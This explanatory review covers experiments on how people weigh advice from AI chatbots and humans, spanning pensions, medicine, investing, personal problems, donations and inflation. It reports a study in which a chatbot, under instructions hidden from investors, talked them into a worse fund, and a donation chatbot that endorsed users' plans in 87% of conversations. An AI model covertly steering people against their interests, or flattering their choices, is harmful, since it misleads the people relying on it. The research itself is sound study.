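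If the people who consult the assistant are also the ones who give it the most weight, the adviser's problem is worse than it looks. Suppose that relative trust among people who ask the chatbot is 1 rather than the 0.5 the employer assumed. The employer's best recommendation changes only slightly, from 90.8 to 88, but its expected squared error rises from 34.6 to 90. A mistake about relative trust therefore affects what the adviser should recommend less than it affects the adviser's estimate of its remaining influence.

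The City Manager Game is open to this mistake. Its estimate of 0.39 comes from rounds in which everyone saw the personal AI's advice, including the 20 people who never got it when they had to type a code.

### Whether people see through shading

Liu and Sinchaisri also assume that the person takes the adviser's figure at face value. If the woman knew that her former employer shaded its figures by 9.2, she could add 9.2 back, and the employer would gain nothing. It might then shade its figures further, which might lead her to make a larger correction.

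She could become suspicious without working any of this out. Shading widens the gap between the employer's figure and the chatbot's from 30 to 39, and someone who sees both may decide that the employer is wrong. Some evidence suggests that such disagreements affect credibility. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes research in which participants had a mental health consultation with a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then got a second opinion from an AI system. How credible participants found the doctor depended on whether the AI system agreed. But the doctor had sought that second opinion, and a patient who brings one along may react differently.

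A loss of credibility could easily cancel the benefit of shading. If the wider gap led the woman to halve the weight she gives the employer relative to her own view, she would settle on 110.2 after consulting the chatbot. That is slightly further from the target than the 110 she would have reached if the employer had recommended 100 and kept her trust. Including the cases where she doesn't consult the chatbot, the expected squared error would be 62, compared with 50 for the straightforward recommendation. Participants in the game had little chance to reduce the weight they gave the advice in this way, since nobody told them about the policy and each saw only five shaded recommendations.

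### What human advisers do when clients consult an AI

Doctors in one large experiment did the opposite of shading. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who had booked online with 117 doctors at a Chinese hospital. Patients used it before 17% of the visits for which they had access. Its advice favoured diagnostic tests over medicines. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, but usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines.

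Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. For patients who used the chatbot, the estimated changes were 27 and 16 points. Most of the change came from doctors who had said they were open to what patients learn elsewhere. A doctor who wanted to offset the chatbot's influence would have argued harder for medicines and been slower to order tests.

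The same doctors treated patients without access no differently from colleagues whose patients never had the chatbot. This is only weak evidence against the model, because patients had used the chatbot before about 9% of these doctors' visits in the study, and the model implies that advisers should hardly shade their advice at so low a rate. The survey results are harder to reconcile with the model, since 81% of the chatbot users who responded said they had told their doctor, who could then have tried to offset the chatbot's influence in full. But the model does not allow for an adviser who learns something from the patient's account, or who gives way to a patient who would rather have a test than a prescription.

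The experiment also supports the model's assumption that advisers can at least partly predict what an assistant will recommend. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. Each model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of its mentions of them. For medicines, the share ranged from 10% to 56%, so a doctor could have guessed the direction of the advice but not its strength.

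Patients with access were also less likely to say they intended to comply fully with the doctor (84.5%, compared with 90% of other patients). But they bought the prescribed medicines and completed the tests about as often as the others. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the difference in stated intentions may partly reflect who replied.

Advisers can also respond by making less effort, which the model leaves out. Four experiments in *Offended by the algorithm* (Spassova and Palmeira, 2026) asked people to imagine that a client they had advised had also consulted an AI. They were less motivated to work with such a client than with one who had gone to a second human adviser, and they considered the client less competent and less warm. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports that each experiment had roughly 180 to 300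 participants and that those in the first had real experience as advisers.

The reaction persisted even when the client had used the AI only for background information. According to Monash University's *Revealed*, advisers react this way because they consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted by the comparison. But these clients were imagined, and in one scenario the client had also taken the business elsewhere by booking a trip through an AI travel agent. The hospital's doctors, who met real patients, don't seem to have taken offence. Of the doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot, 37% called communication very smooth, compared with 31% of the other doctors. With 171 doctors answering, that difference could be due to chance.

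Spassova advises clients to avoid, for now, telling their advisers that they have consulted an AI. In the model, whether keeping quiet helps the client depends on what the adviser wants. If the woman tells her former employer that she has asked the chatbot, the employer can recommend 70 and she will settle on 100, the figure the employer wants. That is good for her if 100 is the fair sum. If the employer chose 100 because it was cheap and the pension is really worth 130, she does better to keep quiet, because she will then settle on about 107.

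## Investment advice: preferring a human and following the AI

Most people say they would rather get investment advice from a human than from an AI. Yet in several experiments with real money, people given an AI's advice followed it at least as closely as people given a human's.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three incentivised experiments with 1,176 participants. Participants who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT followed them more often, and were more satisfied with the advice, than those who received recommendations from a financial professional. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle argues that people don't foresee how they will respond to AI recommendations because they are unsure what AI can do until they see them.

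More investors can choose the professional even if those who choose ChatGPT follow its advice more often. Suppose 60 of 100 investors choose the professional and follow the advice 60% of the time, while 40 choose ChatGPT and follow it 75% of the time. The investors follow the professional in 36 cases and ChatGPT in 30. An experiment that assigned advisers at random would make ChatGPT look more influential, even though more people follow the professional when they can choose.

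A high follow rate doesn't prove that the advice changed anyone's mind, because people also follow recommendations to do what they had already planned. ChatGPT's recommendations may have been closer to what participants wanted. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the general-purpose models in one study recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. If ChatGPT did the same in Merkle's experiments, cautious participants may have followed it because its advice matched what they already preferred.

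Researchers can rule this out by recording what people would do before they get the advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, did so in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to a Russian news site (Antipov, 2026, *Ненавидите нейросети?*). When first asked, most participants said they would prefer financial advice from a human rather than an AI. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount, with real money at stake. In all three experiments, the AI's advice changed their decisions about as much as human advice did.

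In one experiment, Musso and Kappes also found that participants who said they trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice. Colombatto and colleagues found something similar when people planned events with ChatGPT. Confidence in the AI predicted requests for its plan much better than it predicted use of the plan.

Kappes and Musso think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the specific advice it gives. Someone who worries about what AI will do to jobs can still find its reasoning about a bond fund convincing. The experiments didn't test whether the advice was profitable, so they can't show whether the people who distrusted AI were wise to follow it.

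### How much the preference for humans amounts to

A majority for human advisers may not be a strong obstacle to AI advice, because many people in that majority may have only a slight preference. In an earlier stage of the project, Musso (2023, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*) asked participants to mark their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 57, where 50 meant indifference. For example, if 60% of people marked 65 and the rest marked 45, the average would be 57 and a forced choice would produce a clear majority for humans, although nobody felt strongly.

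This stage consisted of two experiments. In one, 138 people made 32 investment decisions each, and in the other, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight of advice was 0.43, close to the usual figure for human advice in other judge-advisor experiments. Overall, the weight didn't differ between the AI and the human adviser, but people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave more weight to advice from that kind. In a conference abstract of the same title, Musso (2024) concludes that preferring advice and using it are independent, which goes too far if strong preferences affect how much weight people give advice.

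Musso also found that people's intention to take an adviser's advice predicted the weight they gave it better than their preference between advisers did. Researchers may therefore predict reliance better by asking people whether they would act on an adviser's advice than by asking which adviser they would rather consult.

Whether people prefer a human adviser to an AI depends on their opinion of both. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies of how people respond to advice about health and finance. Participants preferred human experts to AI, and more strongly for health than for finance. Yet AI advice changed their judgements by similar amounts on both subjects. In the second study, participants said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones. The stronger preference for humans in health may therefore reflect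 a higher opinion of doctors rather than a lower opinion of AI.

A preference for humans may also matter little once people can see a record of performance. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns but had no strong preference about which of the two earned them. Because they were delegating the investing rather than taking advice, the experiment doesn't measure how much weight people give advice, but it is evidence against a deep reluctance to let a machine invest.

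Differences in attitude between groups don't reliably predict which group will respond more to AI advice either. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi compared how 3,600 Americans responded to stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems and a combination of the two. Participants preferred human expertise overall. Women responded more than men to the AI's forecasts, although women are more negative about AI than men are in Pew's surveys.

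### Talking investors into the worse fund

Investors usually can't tell for years whether advice was good, and even then they may confuse good advice with luck. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by using a choice with one right answer.

Each investor in their online experiment received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and decided at the start how much to put into an index fund every time. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The investor then had to choose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. The outcome follows from a simple formula:

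amount received = (investment per period − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Both funds track the same index, so the index's growth doesn't affect which fund is better. For someone who invests 100 units per period, the fees leave 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. The second fund therefore pays about 2% more however the index performs, so economists say it dominates the first. For someone who invests only 45 units, the fees leave 39.1 in the first fund and 37.8 in the second, so the first dominates. The second fund becomes the better one when the investment exceeds about 66.7 units.

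The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount the investor had committed. When the researchers asked it neutrally for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, though, they instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund and didn't tell investors about the instruction. Other investors exchanged messages with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund, also selected at random. Some advisers were ordinary participants, and others said they worked as financial advisers.

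Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who chose it after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
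| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it dissuaded at least 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the better one (29.3 of 63.7 percentage points). For ordinary participants, the figure was 23%. Across instructions to promote the better or the worse fund, investors with the neutral chatbot chose the better fund 60.8% of the time, about as often as investors with no adviser. People followed the chatbot in both cases, so whether it helped or harmed them depended on its instructions.

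The chatbots' lead over professionals is less certain. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and they were split between advisers who promoted the better fund and advisers who promoted the worse one. When advisers promoted the worse fund, the chatbots' lead was under four points and could be due to chance.

Financial knowledge gave limited protection against bad advice. People who invested at least 67 units had higher financial literacy on average, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did after the neutral chatbot promoted the other fund. Many of them may never have worked out which fund was better. The fund with the lower percentage fee was right for this group, but 72% of the people who invested less also chose it without advice, although it was wrong for them. The natural rule of thumb of picking the lower percentage could therefore explain much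 of the larger investors' success. Good advice helped the smaller investors. The share of them who chose correctly rose from 28% without advice to 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted the right fund and 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. The human advisers' clients had received a similar warning. Greubel and colleagues expected the warning to make investors more sceptical of the bank's chatbot than of the neutral one, but it made no measurable difference. The University of Bayreuth (2026) concluded in a press release that disclosing conflicts of interest offered little protection.

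The estimate doesn't rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose correctly was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 9 points. The warning was also weak, because investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it. A warning such as "The bank receives £2.50 if you choose the first fund" might have had more effect, because investors would have known which recommendation to suspect.

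The woman with the pension offer could face the same difficulty if her former employer provided a chatbot to explain the buyout. She would know the employer had an interest in the outcome, but she would still have to judge the chatbot's arithmetic. A general-purpose assistant may not be safer just because it has no stake in her pension, since the neutral chatbot in the experiment also seemed to have no stake and its hidden instructions were just as effective.

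### When a banker approves the advice

Customers of a large German savings bank relied more on AI advice when a human had been involved in producing it. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz built a machine-learning model that advised on investing in personal loans, a product the bank was considering. Bankers saw the model's advice and made the final decision on what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice given without lowering its average quality.

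The researchers then approached customers visiting the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. The customers assessed the risk of each loan and made a first decision. Before making their final decision, they received one of three kinds of advice at random. One group got the model's advice, described as coming from an AI. A second group got the advice the bankers had approved or changed, described as the joint work of a banker and an AI. A third got the same advice as the second group, but described as coming from a human.

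Customers' final investments matched the joint advice from a banker and the AI more closely than the AI's own advice, especially for riskier loans, and customers earned more as a result. The joint advice was equally persuasive whether or not customers knew that an AI had helped to produce it, so the presence of a human seems to have been what mattered.

Comparing the AI's own advice with the joint advice doesn't isolate the effect of human involvement, because the bankers had altered some recommendations. Yang and colleagues ran a further online experiment to find out why the human mattered. People felt more emotional trust in advice that involved a human, especially when the investment was uncertain. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, describes this as greater "decision comfort". The experiment found no evidence that people thought a banker had improved the quality of the advice.

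This kind of trust is different from believing that the adviser is accurate. Someone may think a model predicts which borrowers will repay as well as a banker does, and still find it easier to risk her money when a banker has looked at the loan. Rating scales that measure only perceived accuracy would miss this effect. The people in the field experiment may also have been unusually attached to bankers, because the researchers recruited them inside bank branches, which excluded customers who do everything by phone.

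### What could explain the different results

This may be partly because people respond to the text of the advice as well as to its label. The bank's model produced recommendations but couldn't answer objections as a chatbot could. In the fund experiment, the chatbot had to persuade people while competing with human advisers who wrote their own messages. In experiments that change only the label, an AI can't benefit from explaining its advice better.

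Greubel and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that neither conversation length nor the types of argument explained the chatbot's advantage. Investors most often sent just one message to either kind of adviser. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%, but adjusting for such differences left the chatbot's lead almost unchanged.

They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser had been from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbot's lead from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but the lead was 6.3 points when the analysis also included measures of language style. This suggests the chatbot was more successful because its arguments were better. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, and it may give higher ratings to arguments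 that resemble its own. Human raters or a different model would be a stronger test.

The label itself affects how much weight people give advice, but the effect varies between studies. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to numerical estimates labelled as coming from an algorithm. In a master's dissertation, Roberts ran a judge-advisor experiment on investment decisions with 384 participants and found that they gave more weight to advice labelled as human. Musso and Kappes found little difference between the labels. To separate the effect of the label from that of the text, researchers could have ChatGPT and a professional each write a recommendation, then show each text to some people under its true label and to others under the wrong one. If Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT because of what it wrote, they should also follow its text when they believe a professional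 wrote it.

Differences in the stakes might also explain some of the conflict. The preference for following human advice that the American Marketing Association describes is weaker when the stakes are low. Most of the experiments on investment advice used real money, but the amounts could be very small. In the fund experiment, the index grew by 18% per period on average, so an investor who chose the worse fund could expect to lose at most about 9 pence, while a human adviser stood to gain £2.50. Few investors therefore had much reason to spend ten minutes checking the advice.

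People might check advice more carefully, or feel more need of a human, if their life savings were at stake, but there is little evidence on this. Roberts compared high and low stakes and found no effect on the weight of advice, though a student experiment can't realistically put anyone's retirement at risk. Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement mattered more for riskier loans, but risk means uncertainty about the return, which can be high even when the sum is small. King's College London estimates that the models' caution could cost savers who follow their advice up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, although professionals' fees would cancel out much of the advantage of using a human instead.

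Merkle's results also suggest that the timing of the choice matters. Participants who picked an adviser did so before seeing any advice, so they could rely only on their general idea of ChatGPT and of financial professionals. Those who received a recommendation could judge the recommendation itself. If Merkle's explanation is right, letting people read both recommendations before choosing should shrink the majority who prefer the professional.

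Merkle's participants favoured ChatGPT's advice less when they could see how their investments were doing partway through. Merkle's explanation is that the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. Short-term results are a poor way to judge an investment adviser. In each period of the fund experiment, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, which made it far better than the savings account. Yet an investor who watched it for six periods had an 88% chance of seeing at least one fall.

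Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to choose between a human adviser and an AI. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. The affluent Americans in HSBC's poll used AI alongside professionals, and HSBC's *AI makes investors bolder but human expertise rules at decision time* shows the same pattern among about 10,000 investors in ten markets. At least 35% of those 10,000 must both use AI for finance and investment and get their investment ideas mainly from professionals or institutions. A person can prefer a human adviser and still consult a chatbot first, because asking it is quick and doesn't rule out asking the human later.

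Only 12% of these investors called AI the most influential factor in their last decision, but they may not have recognised its influence, just as Merkle's participants failed to anticipate it. For example, an investor who reads a chatbot's answer before seeing her broker may credit the broker with a decision that the answer had already influenced.

People may also avoid the adviser they consider more competent. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. The researchers add that people who admit an embarrassing mistake to a knowledgeable person risk being judged, which can lead them to withhold facts an adviser needs. For example, a man who has hidden a large credit-card debt from his family may take the problem to a chatbot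 even though he thinks a human adviser would give him better advice.

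## From conversation to action: trials on personal problems, donations and spending

Experimenters who give investment advice can see within a minute which fund someone chooses, but they can't check most personal advice that quickly. To find out whether a man with a bad back took a chatbot's advice to stretch every morning, someone has to ask him weeks later. One trial followed up with about 2,000 people in this way, and most said they had taken the advice. In another, people who discussed a real donation with a chatbot found it convincing but gave about as much as people who had talked to nobody. In a third, a few minutes of conversation changed how people's beliefs about inflation affected their spending.

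### Twenty minutes on a personal problem

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the trial on personal problems in July 2025 (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults, chose health, careers or relationships as a subject. They then answered 16 questions meant to identify one problem, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping. Most discussed the problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

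The chatbot's instructions varied in three ways, each with two settings. Its safety instructions were either minimal or detailed; the detailed version told it, for instance, to check for reasons why its advice might be unsuitable. It was told to give either any advice that might help or specific, practical steps, such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed. It was also either given the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers or not. Combining the settings gives eight versions of the chatbot (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), with about 256 people talking to each. Every participant therefore counts towards all three comparisons. To measure the effect of personal details, the researchers could compare about 1,020 people whose chatbot had them with about 1,020 whose chatbot didn't, and both groups contained the same mix of the other settings.

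Another 256 people, the control group, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of working on a problem from the effect of chatting with a friendly chatbot about anything. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Of the three variations in the instructions, only personal details reliably raised the figure, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling the chatbot to give practical steps had no reliable effect, which is surprising if vague advice is harder to act on.

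People followed advice about health most often (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%), perhaps because health advice is easier to act on than career advice. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the overall and by-topic analyses probably didn't cover quite the same people.

Each extra point on a scale of how strongly participants intended to follow the advice, measured straight after the conversation, nearly doubled the odds that they would later report having followed it. Their ratings of how safe and how valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Intentions also predicted the weight of advice in Musso's investment experiments. But in the UK trial participants reported both their intentions and their later actions, and some who remembered saying they would follow the advice may have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't.

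### What the 16 points mean

The 16-point difference is the gap between how often people said they followed advice on problems and how often they said they followed advice on hobbies. The control group also had advice to follow, because the chatbot gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in the hobby conversations without being instructed to. Someone who tried the watercolour paper it suggested had followed its advice, just like someone who started a sleep diary. The control group's rate therefore doesn't measure how often people say "yes" regardless of whether they followed any advice, and the 16 points are not the share of people for whom the advice really worked.

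These figures also don't establish how many people actually followed the advice. The table gives three invented situations that would each produce exactly the trial's percentages.

| Situation | Really followed advice on a problem | Really followed advice on a hobby | Non-followers who claim to have followed (problem) | Non-followers who claim to have followed (hobby) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports accurately | 75.6% | 59.5% | 0% | 0% |
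| Half of all non-followers exaggerate | 51.2% | 19.0% | 50% | 50% |
| People exaggerate more about problems | 40% | 40% | 59% | 33% |

If people exaggerate equally in both groups, the true gap is larger than 16 points (32 in the second row), because exaggeration pushes both figures towards 100%, which narrows the gap. If they exaggerate more about problems, as in the third row, there may be no true gap. This is plausible, because a person who has told a government researcher that she drinks more than she would like has a stronger motive to claim progress than a person who has discussed birdwatching. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that looked better.

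Even accurate reports wouldn't show how much the conversation changed what people did, since some were probably already planning to take the same steps. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with the same kinds of problem but no conversation, and to ask both groups about the same concrete steps, such as seeing a doctor or applying for a job.

Participants were more likely to say they had followed advice that they had earlier rated as more surprising. This suggests they weren't only reporting what they would have done anyway, because a suggestion someone has never considered can't confirm an existing plan. However, the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, and unexpected suggestions may also be easier to remember in the follow-up survey.

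The trial can't show how often people would consult a chatbot about personal problems, because all the participants had agreed to a conversation and the researchers decided what kind. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask chatbots for personal advice. But people who seek such advice may follow it at a different rate from people assigned to receive it, so that figure can't simply be multiplied by 75.6%.

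There is a little evidence that frequent chatbot users are more likely to follow the advice. In the UK trial, the share of people who reported following it rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each step up the scale of how often they used chatbots, though the true difference could be close to zero. Younger people, who also use chatbots more, were also slightly more likely to follow the advice.

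Choice may also affect what people get out of a conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial that required people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group had to discuss personal matters, another had to avoid them, and a third could talk about anything. The conclusion in the paper's title is about emotional support, not whether people follow advice, but it is still a reason to be careful about applying results from assigned conversations to people who start their own.

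### Whether people are more careful when more is at stake

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences. They had GPT-4o pick out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take, then combined the ratings into a single score for the stakes. More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when its stakes were "high" or "very high", and the score had no clear relationship with whether people followed the advice.

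The evidence that people ignored the stakes is weaker than this suggests. Only seven people in the trial fell into the "very high" category. For a typical participant, one extra point on the stakes score was estimated to lower the chance of following the advice from 75.6% to about 74%, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall to 72% to no fall at all. The score probably spanned several points, so the difference between trivial and weighty advice could have been substantial.

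The researchers couldn't ethically assign serious problems to people, so those who received high-stakes advice also differed from the rest in other ways. Someone facing redundancy, for example, may be more cautious about advice but also more desperate to act. If these two effects cancel out, people will follow advice about equally often whatever the stakes, even if higher stakes do make them more careful.

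The stakes score and the participant's report can also refer to different advice. The score described one piece of advice, but a 20-minute conversation usually contains many. For example, the chatbot might tell the woman with the pension offer to turn down the lump sum and to look up what state pension she can expect. If she looks it up but still accepts the lump sum, she can truthfully say that she followed the chatbot's advice, and her answer will be paired with the high stakes score for the advice she rejected.

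The seriousness of the problem, unlike that of the advice, affected whether people followed the advice. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow it, and those with the most severe problems were the least likely, at 62%. This would be surprising if people followed a chatbot regardless of their situation. Those with the most severe problems may have been more careful or less able to act.

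Even if participants followed advice equally often whatever the stakes, that wouldn't prove poor calibration, which depends on whether the advice is right. As far as the researchers could tell, the advice was about equally safe at all stakes. A separate model, trained on ratings by doctors, therapists and other professionals, checked every message before the participant saw it and replaced any that looked harmful. Later inspection found potential harm in only 0.09% of messages, and flags were no more common in high-stakes conversations. So participants had few bad suggestions to reject. Higher stakes do justify more checking, because mistakes do more harm, but the trial didn't record whether people checked.

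The Norwegian game show and Roberts's investment experiment also gave no evidence that stakes had an effect. But neither involved life-changing decisions, and the UK trial included almost none. It is still unknown whether people take more care with a chatbot's advice when a house or a marriage depends on it.

### Following without feeling better

Although three in four people acted on a problem that was bothering them, discussing a problem did not measurably improve well-being compared with discussing a hobby. The researchers combined answers to questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Between 6% and 8% of people in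 each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no sign that the subject of the conversation made a difference.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't. But this was also true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger (0.17, compared with 0.11 for personal problems). The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both feel better over the next few weeks and report following advice, whatever it is about.

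The lack of benefit is indirect evidence that, among the 75.6%, the steps were mostly small, people would have taken them anyway, or some people didn't take them. Two or three weeks may also be too short for a new habit or a job application to bring a benefit. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none.

### A real donation

The UK trial relied on participants' own reports, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used a decision they could observe. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

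Of the 572 people in the experiment, 423 made this decision. Some first discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant, who had received much the same instructions as the chatbot. The rest talked to nobody. Before the chat, those with an adviser stated how much they thought they would give.

| Adviser | People deciding | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
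| ChatGPT-5.5 | 144 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | 129 | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between the groups was large enough to rule out chance. Yet people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice much more convincing. They also said it had changed their minds somewhat more.

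The human advisers were weak competition for the chatbot. They were strangers with no expertise, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Although Maier and colleagues had assured everyone that there was no deception, only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to one. When the researchers repeated the main analysis with only those 64%, donations still didn't differ, but it was no longer clear that the chatbot and human advisers differed in how much people said the advice had changed their minds.

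People's trust in the chatbot was also only weakly correlated with how much they said its advice had changed their minds (0.17). Among people with a human adviser, the correlation was 0.42. Because people knew the chatbot was an AI, many may have rated it highly for honesty and competence but still thought that how much to give away was their own decision.

### From inflation to the household budget

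In the donation experiment, people decided about one sum of money on the spot. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied how people's expectations about prices affect what they spend. In textbook models, people who expect prices to rise quickly have a reason to buy sooner, but real households respond much less than the models imply. Galashin (2023), in *Essays on Economics of Beliefs*, gave expert forecasts to a large bank's credit card customers. The forecasts strongly changed the customers' expectations but did not change their card spending or stated plans in the way standard models predict.

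Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that people often don't know what to do with such a belief. A man who learns that inflation will be high could buy a car now, pay down his mortgage or move his savings, but if he doesn't know which would suit him, he may do nothing. If so, advice should change how his expectations affect his spending.

To test this, they needed to change expectations and advice separately. In July 2026, they randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups.

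| | No conversation | Conversation with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No information about inflation | Control group | AI only |
| Told what inflation had been | Information only | Information and AI |

The conversations lasted up to five minutes and dealt with inflation and what it meant for the person's spending and saving. Learning the actual rate of past inflation changes people's expectations for reasons unrelated to their income or temperament. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Inflation Expectations on Households' Beliefs and Actions*, explain that this lets economists identify how expectations affect behaviour. Otherwise, people who expect high inflation might spend differently only because they are poorer or more anxious.

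The strength of the link is called the pass-through, and with four groups it can be worked out twice:

pass-through without AI = (spending in the information group − spending in the control group) / (expected inflation in the information group − expected inflation in the control group)

pass-through with AI = (spending in the combined group − spending in the AI-only group) / (expected inflation in the combined group − expected inflation in the AI-only group)

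Suppose, with invented figures, that the information lowers expected inflation by two percentage points whether or not people talk to the AI. If planned spending then falls by 1% among people who didn't talk to it, the pass-through is 0.5. If planned spending doesn't change among people who did, the pass-through is 0, and the conversation has stopped the change in expectations from affecting spending plans.

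Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the conversation changed the pass-through to both planned and actual spending. People mostly asked about their own household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back, whereas the textbook response to rising prices is to buy early. People's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

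So advice can affect what people do with a belief without improving the belief. Weight of advice doesn't measure this influence, because the assistant isn't offering a rival estimate of inflation. The influence also makes calibrated reliance harder, because someone who understands inflation no better after the conversation has little basis for judging whether the recommendation to cut back was right for her.

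As in the UK trial, the researchers decided who would have a conversation. Many participants might never have thought of asking a chatbot about inflation, and those who would have asked may respond differently from the rest.

### Why the donations didn't move

Judging by the ratings, the chatbot in the donation experiment was at least as persuasive as one would expect a widely used assistant to be. Its conversations lasted about four minutes, close to the limit in the spending trial. Yet it had no detectable effect on the average donation, possibly because the experiment was too small to detect one. The figures imply that the true effect of talking to the chatbot instead of nobody lies between giving about £10 less, which is a third of what people gave unaided, and giving about £1 more. The effect would have had to be about £8 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

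Maier and colleagues also compared how well the data fit "no effect" and a standard alternative in which effects vary in size. For the chatbot against no adviser, the data were only 2.4 times as likely under "no effect", which is weak evidence for it. For the chatbot against the human adviser, they were 5.2 times as likely. The alternative allows for quite large effects, so these results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

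Another possibility is that people had already made up their minds. The amount they first said they would give accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Charity is a matter of values, and someone who has decided to split a windfall evenly may see no reason to reconsider on an adviser's account. Five people did make large changes, of more than £50, and four of them reduced their donation.

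But people would also keep to their plans if their adviser told them to, and the chatbot largely did. It explicitly or implicitly endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged one outright. When Maier and colleagues simply asked the model how to divide the money, in 20 separate tests, it gave all £97 to the charity every time. In conversation, it adapted its advice to the person it was talking to, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

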